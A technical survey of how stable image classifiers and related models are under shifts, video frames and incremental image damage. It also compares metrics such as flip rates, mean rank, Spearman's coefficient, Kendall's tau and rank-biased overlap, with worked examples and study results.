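|---|---|---|
| Blurred maxima | 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 | 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 |
| Every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The two sampled rows still differ, but by much less, and their averages now agree.

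To measure the benefit, Zhang defined shift consistency, which he calls classification consistency. It is the probability that a network gives the same top prediction for two randomly shifted copies of an image:

consistency = the average, over images X and random shifts s and t, of 1 if f(X shifted by s) = f(X shifted by t), and 0 otherwise.

One minus the consistency is therefore a flip probability. Both copies may be shifted, so this probability can differ from the flip rate measured against the original image, as the noise example in the first section showed. It also depends on the largest shift allowed.

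A blur five positions wide raised ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet from 89.2% to 91.3%, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards information. Consistency improved for every architecture that Zhang tested on ImageNet.

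On ImageNet-P, the same blur lowered ResNet-50's mean flip rate, its average flip probability relative to AlexNet's, from 57.99 to 51.18. The plain flip probabilities show where the gain came from:

| Perturbation | ResNet-50 | With the five-wide blur | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.86% | 3.78% | −22% |
| Rotation | 6.79% | 5.67% | −17% |
| Scale | 11.32% | 9.45% | −17% |
| Tilt | 4.01% | 3.44% | −14% |
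| Zoom blur | 4.29% | 3.72% | −13% |
| Shot noise | 17.38% | 15.22% | −12% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.04% | 12.39% | −12% |
| Snow | 7.54% | 6.76% | −10% |
| Motion blur | 6.00% | 5.44% | −9% |
| Brightness | 3.03% | 3.15% | +4% |

Stability under translation improved most, as the theory predicts, followed by stability under the other three perturbations that move the picture. Stability under noise also improved, because a blur averages out random speckle. The blurred network did slightly worse only on brightening, which neither moves the picture nor adds fine detail.

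Networks don't seem to learn this solution through training. On CIFAR-10, when Zhang let training adjust the blur instead of fixing it, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-wide filter. Training rewards correct answers, with no direct reward for giving the same answer to two shifted copies of an image.

Blurring only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own methods and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions for small embedded photographs, and up to 20% for atypical crops. They explain that later steps in a network can bring back the fine detail that the blur removed. Suppose that blurring and sampling turn a single bright point into the row 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same point shifted by one position into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step passes on only values above 5, as a common kind of network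 unit can, the first row gives nothing and the second gives a positive value. Zhang also left the first downsampling step of ResNet-50 without a blur to save computation, which may have limited the gain.

### Neighbouring frames of real videos

A one-pixel shift is an artificial change that a camera rarely produces exactly. Neighbouring video frames provide natural perturbations, since they usually show the same thing with small changes in position, pose, light and focus. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, from existing video collections. From each video they took a random frame, the anchor, and up to ten frames on either side, all within about 0.3 seconds of it.

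Two frames close in time can look very different. A fast pan can change the whole scene in a fraction of a second, and a dog can turn its face away. If a classifier's answer then changes, it may be responding correctly to a different picture. Four people therefore checked 71,660 pairs, each an anchor and a neighbouring frame. They viewed one pair at a time because people watching a sequence easily miss large changes. They marked pairs that differed significantly in motion, background or blur, and pairs in which a distinctive feature was visible in only one frame. They then reviewed the doubtful cases together and kept a frame only if a strict majority judged it similar to the anchor. This left 57,897 frames in 3,139 sets.

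The reviewers also corrected the labels. The source of YTBB-Robust names only one object per frame, so 834 of the 2,030 anchors they kept needed additional labels. Without them, a classifier that named a second object in the picture would have been marked wrong.

The review slightly reduced the measured loss of accuracy between anchors and neighbouring frames. For a ResNet-152 further trained on video frames, the loss fell from 16.2 to 14.6 points on the ImageNet-Vid frames and from 10.0 to 8.2 points on YTBB-Robust. The review therefore showed that most of the loss occurred on frames that people considered practically the same.

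These losses are large partly because of the scoring. Shankar and colleagues count a set as correct only if the classifier is right on the worst of the similar frames:

worst-frame accuracy = 1 − (1/N) × the sum, over all N sets, of the largest error in the set,

where an error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. One wrong answer among 20 frames therefore costs the whole set, whereas it would barely lower an average over frames. Image vulnerability and the instance flip rate, from the first section, differ in the same way, but worst-frame accuracy uses the correct label, so a change from one wrong answer to another makes no difference.

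The scoring also helps explain why a concurrent study by Gu and colleagues found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers over the same 0.3 seconds. They looked at frames a given distance from the anchor and measured how often a correct answer stayed correct. Under the stricter worst-frame rule, an independent 1% chance of error on each of 20 frames would make about 18% of sets count as wrong. The effect is smaller in real videos because errors cluster. Worst-frame accuracy suits uses such as driving, where a single wrong frame can do damage. An average better shows how often a viewer will see a wrong label.

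Shankar and colleagues tested more than 45 classifiers and reported median accuracy losses of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The conference version, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), repeats both figures. The model-by-model results in the 2019 version have medians of about 17 and 15, so the 10-point figure may understate the typical classifier's loss on YTBB-Robust.

More accurate classifiers also did better on the worst frames, but the gap between their anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy often remained. Training a ResNet-50 on video frames raised its accuracy on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the gap stayed at 15 points. On YTBB-Robust, the same kind of training reduced the gap from 13.2 to 9.4 points. Training with added noise, blur or compression didn't reduce the gap substantially on either set.

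### Small shifts in networks since 2020

Newer image classifiers still change their answers when a picture moves by a pixel, although the best of them do so less often. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested several on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object stays in view. The crop was moved by a few pixels, as a slight turn of the camera would do, so that a strip of the scene disappears on one side and a new strip appears on the other. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are large networks trained on very large image collections, and AFC is a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing. The table gives the share of photographs whose prediction flips under a random shift and under the worst shift within the limit.

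| Network | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, up to 9 pixels | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

ResNet50's 5.5% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured with crops in PyTorch. OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet50, so a huge training set alone does not solve the problem. The tests used full-size photographs, and the newer networks' predictions might flip more often on small photographs surrounded by a border.

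Shifman and Weiss also tested one-pixel shifts, using each network's internal representation to find the picture most similar to each image among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40% of images, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar. That figure doesn't count label flips. Several of the 1,300 may be almost equally close, so the test can register changes far too small to affect a label.

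Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have a similar downsampling problem. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. This is equivalent to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width, and a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a transformer called XCiT-Small so that the output of each step either shifts with the picture or doesn't depend on its position. The share of predictions that survived a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy was almost unchanged, at 81.8% compared with 82.0% for the original. Training took 487 hours instead of 69.

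Those figures are for cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. Such shifts lose no information, which makes exact guarantees possible. Adaptive polyphase sampling keeps the sampling grid with the most energy instead of always starting from the same corner, so the chosen grid moves with the picture. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, it gave 100% consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts. For half-pixel cyclic shifts it gave 94.0%, compared with 99.4% for their own network. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a new downsampling method and reports 100% consistency on three sets of small images. The proof again assumes that the picture wraps around.

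The guarantees fail for real camera movement because it doesn't wrap around. AFC's flips in the table are an example. When Michaeli and Soudry moved the crop or shifted the picture by a fraction of a pixel, their network was more stable than the other transformers they tried, but not fully stable.

The remedy that Shifman and Weiss propose needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every smaller crop within the picture, and the network classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop is usually still in the picture and still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same input as before. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, the probability that an adversary can change the output with a shift of up to Δ pixels is at most

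1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

for a picture n pixels wide and a crop k pixels wide. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the bound is about 9%. In practice, the method reduced DINOv2's worst-case flips for one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to 1.2%, because the network often gives the same label even when the crop changes. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, since a smaller crop shows less of the scene, and the guarantee weakens as the shifts grow.

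Older designs remain in use, and aliasing still limits them. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced the final layers of VGG-16, which depend on absolute position, with an average over all positions. Under shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average relative loss of performance fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss rose and fell periodically with the size of the shift, as the pooling windows moved in and out of alignment with the image.

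## Following the correct label's rank through thirty steps of image damage

In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler (2022) tested how much image damage a classifier can take before it fails, and how badly it then fails. Swingler damaged photographs in 30 steps and took three measurements at each step. One is the rank of the correct label, which remains informative after the top prediction is wrong. Swingler calls the resulting curves degradation profiles.

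### The operators

Swingler tested three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and InceptionV3. He damaged 590 photographs with fourteen operators, which are fixed recipes for altering a picture. Most of them add to the damage already done, so their steps are cumulative. Two examples show how they work:

- Random boxes draws small black rectangles at random places, with sides of 2 to 5 pixels, also chosen at random. Each level adds (h + w)/10 of them to a picture h pixels high and w pixels wide. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that fits Swingler's published counts, that makes about 45 new boxes per level.
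- Fade to black is deterministic. Each level multiplies every colour value of every pixel by 0.9, so 35% of the brightness remains after 10 levels, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30.

Fade to greyscale works like fade to black but reduces only the saturation, leaving about 4% of the colour at the end. Other operators draw thin lines, blur the picture, swap pixels, add fog or compress the file. Only one is an adversarial attack, which uses the network's own gradients to push the picture away from the correct answer.

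### Accuracy, rank and probability

At each level Swingler computed the accuracy, the average rank of the correct label and the average probability the network gave that label. He ranked the top class 0 and the second 1, so random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give an average rank of about 500.

InceptionV3 had the best average across the operators on all three measures. Swingler also lists how much damage it took to reduce each network's accuracy to 50%. The table shows some of these amounts.

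| Damage at 50% accuracy | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black lines, one pixel wide | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Small black boxes | 90 | 224 | 176 |
| Share of pixels changed by the boxes | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| Passes of a 5-by-5 blur | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Pixels swapped at random | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| Average pixel value after fading to black (originally 151) | 18 | 31 | 8 |
| Steps of the gradient attack | 1 | 5 | 22 |

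ResNet50 lost half its accuracy at 90 boxes, which is only two levels of damage and almost at the start of the scale. But all three networks kept about 80% accuracy when the pictures had faded to grey. InceptionV3 withstood the most damage in 11 of the 14 cases that Swingler lists. EfficientNetB0 did better with boxes and with fewer colours, and the two tied on fading to white. EfficientNetB0's lead on boxes was only one level, with 224 boxes (five levels) against InceptionV3's 176 (four levels).

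The averages combine ordinary image damage with a gradient attack fitted to each network, and the attack counts the same as any other operator. If one network classifies every attacked picture correctly at some level and another classifies none correctly, the attack alone separates their average accuracies by 7 percentage points. InceptionV3 would probably still lead without the attack, given its results on the other operators.

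### What the mean rank adds and hides

Accuracy is the same whether the correct label falls from first place to second or to rank 300, but these are different failures. A second look or some knowledge of the context might recover the right answer when it is in second place, whereas a fall to rank 300 means the network no longer recognizes the object.

A single large fall can dominate the mean rank. The table compares three invented sets of ten pictures, with first place counted as 0.

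| Ranks of the correct label | Accuracy | Mean rank | Median rank | Share in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0, one at 300 | 90% | 30 | 0 | 90% |
| All ten at 30 | 0% | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| All ten at 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The first two sets have the same mean rank, although one network is nearly always right and the other never is. Accuracy separates those two but is equally low for the second and third sets. A rising rank profile can therefore reflect small drops for many labels or large drops for a few, and plotting the median or the top-five share beside it would help to tell which.

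Researchers have studied such choices for knowledge graphs, where a program ranks candidates to complete a fact. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) compares the mean rank with the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/r, where r is 1 for first place. The mean rank depends mostly on large ranks, and the mean reciprocal rank on small ones. The mean reciprocal rank is 0.90, 0.03 and 0.50 for the three sets above, so it separates them, but it would hardly change if the label at 300 fell to 900. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) advises against relying on the mean reciprocal rank and notes that every improvement changes the mean rank. Hoyt and colleagues regard the theoretical case against the mean reciprocal rank as disputed.

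They also warn against comparing mean ranks between tasks with different numbers of candidates. A mean rank of 30 is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but it is about what guessing would give among 60. One way to correct for this is to divide the mean rank by the value expected from guessing.

The probability curve is most useful before the label loses first place, because it shows declines that affect neither accuracy nor rank. Once the label's probability is close to zero, the curve hardly distinguishes 10th place from 300th, and the rank is more informative. Probabilities are also hard to compare between networks because of the calibration problem that led Hendrycks and Dietterich to leave them out of ImageNet-P. All three of Swingler's measures follow only one label. Measuring how the other 999 classes moved requires comparing whole rankings, for example with Spearman's coefficient.

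### How the pictures were chosen and shown

The 590 photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had been trained on them. Their margins are probably wider on these pictures than on new ones, so the profiles may overstate how stable all three networks would be in use.

Swingler also kept only pictures that ResNet50 classified correctly. This makes ResNet50's accuracy curve identical to a stability curve, because the correct label is always its original top prediction and every error is therefore a change from that prediction. The selection doesn't guarantee the same for the other two networks, although Swingler describes all three as starting from 100%. It also affects the comparison, because ResNet50 starts with a perfect score that includes some pictures it only narrowly classified correctly, and damage can only lower that score. Using only pictures that all three networks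 classified correctly would have made a fairer starting point.

Each network classified each picture once per level, even for the random operators. With 590 pictures, the sampling error on an accuracy of 50% is about ±4 percentage points, so chance alone does not explain the large differences in the table. An individual picture's path is much less certain, because a box may or may not land on the cat's face. If it does, it stays there at all later levels, so a smooth curve does not prove precision. The section on repeated runs covers how many repeats such operators need.

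Swingler chose the step sizes by experiment to bring accuracy close to zero after 30 levels, though the greyscale operator never brought it that low. Level 10 of one operator is therefore not comparable with level 10 of another, and an average over operators depends partly on the step sizes he chose.

### When the steps grow too large

A perturbation is supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. At level 30, the boxes would cover nearly 40% of the picture, judging by the coverage Swingler reports for 224 boxes, and a picture faded to black would keep 4% of its brightness. A wrong answer at that point may only mean that the image no longer shows enough to identify the object. Swingler argues that people would still recognize the objects, but he didn't test any human observers. He prints examples in which the object remains clear although InceptionV3's accuracy has fallen below 10%.

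Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured how accurately 7,718 online participants classified damaged images. They scored each image from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost), using a formula that estimates how much visual information survives. People's accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. That turning point would be a reasonable place to stop treating a change as a perturbation. The formula works only for changes to pixel values, so it can't score shifts or rotations.

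On the same scale, the five fixed levels of ImageNet-C were unevenly spaced. For nine corruptions, they covered between 33% and 59% of the range, and for Gaussian noise they left out almost everything below 0.5. The spacing can change which network ranks higher. For example, one version of ResNet-50 had higher accuracy than another on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but a lower average over the whole scale.

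Level numbers are no more comparable for newer models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports tests of nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, a high level of darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while a low level of glass blur lowered it by 8.1. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) proposes attaching standard image-quality scores to every level. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses, for each model, the lowest tested level that lowers its accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. This makes the accuracy loss similar across models, which is useful for studying something else, but it removes the difference that a robustness comparison is meant to find.

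Training a network on heavily damaged pictures can also show whether they still contain enough information to identify the correct label. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built six artificial distortions, each with five levels running from nearly perfect recognition down to chance. They then trained a large network on pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on pictures rebuilt as mosaics of smaller ones, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. The damaged pictures therefore still contained much of the information, though perhaps not in a form that people could use.

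Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best of these participants overall. Shen and colleagues had found no network that matched average human accuracy over the full range they tested. The two studies used different distortions and different selections of networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that experiments can't all assume the same limit on what people can still recognize.

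### First flip, number of flips and area under the curve

A long sequence can be summarized in several ways, and the choice affects which sequence looks most stable. The first-flip step is the first step at which the prediction differs from the original. The number of flips is how many times the prediction changes from one step to the next. If the steps are evenly spaced, the area under the curve amounts to an average over all steps of either accuracy or agreement with the original prediction. ImageNet-C's average over five levels of severity is a coarse version of this measure.

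*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the issue with a question about drinks, posed for one picture and seven increasingly blurred versions of it. The first row of the table is the paper's example, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| Answers, starting with the original | First flip | Number of flips | Steps that agree with the original |
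|---|---|---|---|
| A A A C C A C A | step 3 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| A A A C C C C C | step 3 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| A A A A A A A C | step 7 | 1 | 6 of 7 |

The first two sequences fail at the same step, but only the first returns to A. The second looks as stable as the third if we count flips, although the second fails four steps earlier.

Zhou and colleagues therefore count an answer as unchanged only if it has matched the original at every step so far. Adding up the share of such answers over all steps gives the average number of steps before the first flip. The stricter rule made a large difference in their tests of three models on twelve benchmarks. At the strongest blur, 49.2% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched the original, but only 32.2% had matched it at every step. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B, the figures were 57.6% and 48.1%. The rule also reduces lucky matches. A model guessing between two answers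 would match the original half the time at any one step, but only once in 128 times at all seven.

One unlucky draw can decide the first flip, so this measure suits deterministic operators better than random ones. The area is steadier but doesn't show the shape of the decline. A network whose accuracy falls evenly from 100% to zero has the same area as one that stays at 100% until halfway and then drops to zero, yet only the second is reliable under mild damage. *MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark of damaged medical images, describes a similar "cliff effect", in which many models lose little accuracy at the first level of damage and much more at the second.

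### Medical images faded to black

The closest recent counterpart to Swingler's experiment is in Hao and Floresca's *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026). They added increasing noise or blur to medical images over 14 steps, ending with an entirely black image. Of the three vision-language models they screened, only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on the undamaged images to track as the damage increased. They recorded the first level at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to the score a model would get by always naming the most common class in the sample. Under noise, this was level 4 for retinal scans, level 3 for skin lesions and level 8 for yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Four separate draws of the noise gave the same three levels.

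A model can keep giving the correct answer even when the image is completely black. On the radiology questions, 37 of 128 answers stayed correct at every level of noise and then on the black image, and for 34 of them the correct answer was "No". Hao and Floresca write that this "is not a robustness result", since the answer didn't depend on the picture. On the skin lesions, MedGemma chose option A for all 346 black images. It was therefore right on the 64 whose correct answer was A, which looks like a recovery in the record of those cases.

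The correct label's rank would add little here, because the model had only three to eight options. Selecting cases by their correct answers is still a problem, however. When Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the options, the model still gave a confident, correct answer for only 39.6% of the selected skin-lesion cases with undamaged images.

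## Spearman's coefficient and other ways to compare two rankings

Swingler's rank profiles track one label and the top-5 distance in ImageNet-P tracks five, whereas a rank correlation uses the ranks of all classes. It is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. It reflects changes below the top prediction, which a flip count misses. With many classes, however, a change in the top prediction barely affects it, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that the classifier's answer stayed the same.

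### Spearman's coefficient as a correlation of ranks

Suppose a classifier ranks n classes before and after a perturbation. Write rᵢ for the rank of class i before and sᵢ for its rank after, with averages r̄ and s̄. Spearman's coefficient, usually written ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks:

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

If no two classes have the same score, both lists contain the numbers from 1 to n, each in some order. They therefore have the same average, (n + 1)/2, and the same sum of squared deviations from it, V = n(n² − 1)/12, so the denominator is V.

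The numerator, which we can call C, follows from the rank differences dᵢ = rᵢ − sᵢ. Because the two averages are equal, dᵢ is also the difference between the two deviations. Squaring it and adding up over all classes gives

Σd² = V + V − 2C, so C = V − Σd²/2.

Dividing C by V gives the short formula:

ρ = 1 − Σd²/(2V) = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For five classes, n(n² − 1) is 120. If the first two classes swap places, each moves by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9.

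The short formula fails when classes have equal scores. Tied classes usually get the average of the ranks they share, so two classes tied for 2nd and 3rd place both get rank 2.5. The two lists of ranks may then have different sums of squares, and the full correlation formula is the right one. For example, suppose a program reports a score for its top class only and sets the other four to zero. The top class has rank 1 and the others share rank 3.5. If a perturbation changes the top class from cat to lynx, the short formula gives 0.375, but the correlation of the ranks is −0.25. If all the scores are equal, the ranks don't vary and the coefficient is undefined.

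### Why a flip can leave the coefficient near 1

Spearman's coefficient gives every place in the ranking the same weight. With five classes, swapping either the first two or the last two gives a coefficient of 0.9, but only swapping the first two changes the predicted class.

The problem grows with the number of classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, swapping the top two leaves the coefficient at 0.99999999. Reversing the order of the bottom 500 lowers it to 0.75, although the top 500 haven't moved and no user would notice a difference. The coefficient is still 0.994 if the top class drops to last place and the others each move up by one, but it is −0.994 if the top class stays first and the other 999 reverse their order.

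For a 1,000-class task, an average Spearman coefficient alone gives almost no information about how often the predicted class flips. The lower ranks can also be very unstable, because a tiny perturbation can reorder hundreds of irrelevant classes with nearly equal scores.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule

Kendall's tau compares the classes in pairs. A pair is discordant if the two rankings put its members in opposite orders. With D discordant pairs out of n(n − 1)/2,

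τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1)).

Tau is easy to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of classes keeps its order. Swapping two neighbours creates one discordant pair, so with five classes τ is 0.8 whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. With 1,000 classes, swapping the first two gives 0.999996, while reversing the bottom 500 makes 124,750 of the 499,500 pairs discordant and gives about 0.50. Like Spearman's coefficient, tau therefore gives no extra weight to changes at the top of the ranking.

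Spearman's footrule, unlike Spearman's coefficient, adds up the distances that the classes have moved, Σ|dᵢ|, without squaring them. Dividing the total by n gives the average number of places moved. Researchers often divide the total by its largest possible value, n²/2 rounded down, and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity between 0 and 1. The top-5 distance of ImageNet-P is a footrule cut off after the fifth place.

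Spearman's coefficient squares the rank differences, so it gives more weight than the footrule to a few classes that have moved a long way. Two classes that swap places across a gap of ten ranks add 200 to Σd², as much as 100 swaps between neighbours, but they add only 20 to the footrule, as much as ten swaps between neighbours. The footrule is therefore easier to explain to someone who wants to know how far classes typically move.

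### Measures that concentrate on the top

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-ranked classes that two rankings share. It suits an application that shows a shortlist, because it depends on which classes are on the list and ignores their order. With k = 1, the overlap is 0 if the prediction flips and 1 if it doesn't. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either list. If two top-ten lists share five items, their overlap is 0.5 but their Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33.

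Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, combines the overlaps at all depths and gives the upper ones more weight. If A₁ is the top-1 overlap, A₂ the top-2 overlap and so on, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …),

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. For lists of limited length, the weight left over goes to the overlap at the last depth. A smaller p concentrates the weight nearer the top. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry about 65% of it.

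A flip makes A₁ zero, which lowers RBO by at least 1 − p, however many classes there are. An RBO above p therefore rules out a flip. An RBO of p or less doesn't prove there was a flip, because several changes further down the ranking can together lower it by the same amount.

The table applies the measures to the cases above, with the footrule as a similarity and p = 0.9 for RBO.

| Measure | 5 classes, first two swap | 5 classes, last two swap | 1,000 classes, first two swap | 1,000 classes, bottom 500 reverse |
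|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | yes | no | yes | no |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99999999 | 0.75 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.999996 | 0.50 |
| Footrule similarity | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.999996 | 0.75 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

RBO and the flip count are the only measures in the table that treat the swap of the first two as the more serious change in both tasks. However, RBO's value depends on p, so two RBO figures are comparable only if they use the same p.

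Top-k overlap has its own weakness, a sharp cut-off. A class that slips from 5th to 6th place leaves the top five even if its score has hardly changed. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, calculated how much this matters when random noise disturbs the scores of many items. If the true scores follow a bell curve and the noise has the same spread, 75% of all pairs keep their order, but slightly under half of the true top tenth stays in the top tenth. Chance alone would preserve 50% of pairs and 10% of the top tenth, so the overlap falls further towards its chance level. Zuk and colleagues conclude that top-k overlap is much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's tau.

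Rankings are also harder to compare when a program returns only its top few classes, because some classes then appear in only one list. *Methods for comparing rankings of search engine results* (Bar-Ilan, Mat-Hassan and Levene) illustrates the problem with top-ten lists. One solution is to delete the items that only one list contains, renumber the rest and compute the footrule. Two lists that share only two results, ranked 1st and 2nd in one and 9th and 10th in the other, then get a perfect similarity of 1. Another solution, which ImageNet-P's top-5 distance also uses, is to give every missing item the rank just below the list, here 11. The similarity is then 0.055, which better reflects how little the lists agree.

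### Comparing with the previous step or the first

A perturbation sequence produces a series of rankings, so rank correlations, like flip counts, require choosing which earlier version to compare each ranking with. In the next table, the original top class drops by one place at each step.

| Step | Ranking | Spearman with the previous step | Spearman with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cat, lynx, dog, fox, wolf | – | – |
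| 1 | lynx, cat, dog, fox, wolf | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | lynx, dog, cat, fox, wolf | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | lynx, dog, fox, cat, wolf | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | lynx, dog, fox, wolf, cat | 0.9 | 0 |

Each ranking's correlation with the previous one stays at 0.9, while its correlation with the original ranking falls to 0. A sequence of rankings can therefore look stable at every step and still end with one that is uncorrelated with the first.

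Search results also drift in this way, although the query stays the same while the web and the search engine change. Bar-Ilan and colleagues recorded Google's top ten results for "DNA evidence" over three weeks in late 2004. Lists from consecutive days shared 9.1 results on average, but the first and last lists shared only seven.

Averaging over the steps can hide one abrupt change. Suppose that in a sequence of 30 steps, the ranking stays the same at 29 steps and reverses completely at one. The average correlation with the previous step is (29 − 1)/30, or 0.93. The average would be the same if every step reshuffled a few classes and had a correlation of 0.93. If the reversal comes at step 15 and the ranking stays reversed, the average correlation with the original ranking is −0.07, which reveals the change. But if the reversal lasts for only one step, the average correlation with the original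 is also 0.93.

The lowest value in the sequence and the step where it occurs distinguish these cases. The footrule similarity between Google's image results for "Twin towers" on neighbouring days averaged 0.88, but it was 0.50 for the least similar pair of days.

### Rankings of classes, documents and models

Many papers on the stability of machine learning use rank correlations, but the ranked items may be classes, pixels, words, documents or entire models. A high correlation between two rankings of pixels doesn't imply anything about the ranking of classes, so a reader needs to check what the researchers ranked.

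No standard benchmark seems to correlate the full ranking of classes before and after an input change. Later studies of vision and language models mostly count how often the prediction flips. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared all 1,000 class scores of a ResNet-34 before and after replacing some of the network's weights with random values, and found that the scores were clearly correlated. The input images were not changed.

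Document search is a closer parallel, because the program's answer is itself a ranking. In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) used texts from a competition in which students rewrote short documents to raise them in the results for 31 queries. The competition ran for eight rounds, with five or six students per query. Goren and colleagues ranked each round's documents with two programs, RankSVM and LambdaMART, and compared each ranking with the previous round's.

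| Change between consecutive rounds | RankSVM | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|
| Share of document pairs that change order | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Share of comparisons with a new top document | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

RankSVM was the more stable program by all three measures. The students were trying to change the ranking, and their edits could change the correct order, so some of the movement may have been justified. Goren and colleagues therefore also computed versions of the measures that give less weight to a change of order when the documents have changed a lot. RankSVM was more stable by those as well.

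Their experiment also shows an advantage of comparing whole rankings. They trained LambdaMART models of increasing complexity and checked whether the more complex ones were less stable. Complexity had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the share of reordered pairs, but only 0.51 with the share of new top documents. The top document either changes or doesn't, while the number of reordered pairs also reflects smaller movements, so a trend can show up in it with less data.

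A rank correlation between two leaderboards shows how much the ranking of models depends on the test. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which an AI agent repairs a fault in real software and automated tests check the repair. They applied the new tests to the repairs of the 30 leading agents as of December 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

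The Spearman coefficient between the old and new leaderboards was 0.82. By the short formula, that corresponds to a typical move of about five places (the square root of the average squared move). UTBoost, an earlier and much smaller addition to the tests, gave a coefficient of 0.98, or a typical move of under two places. Counting the agents that changed position would have made the two revisions look similar, since 24 of the 30 moved under UTBoost and all 30 under the stricter tests. Only 2.4 percentage points separated first place from fifth, so even small changes in score could reorder the leading agents.

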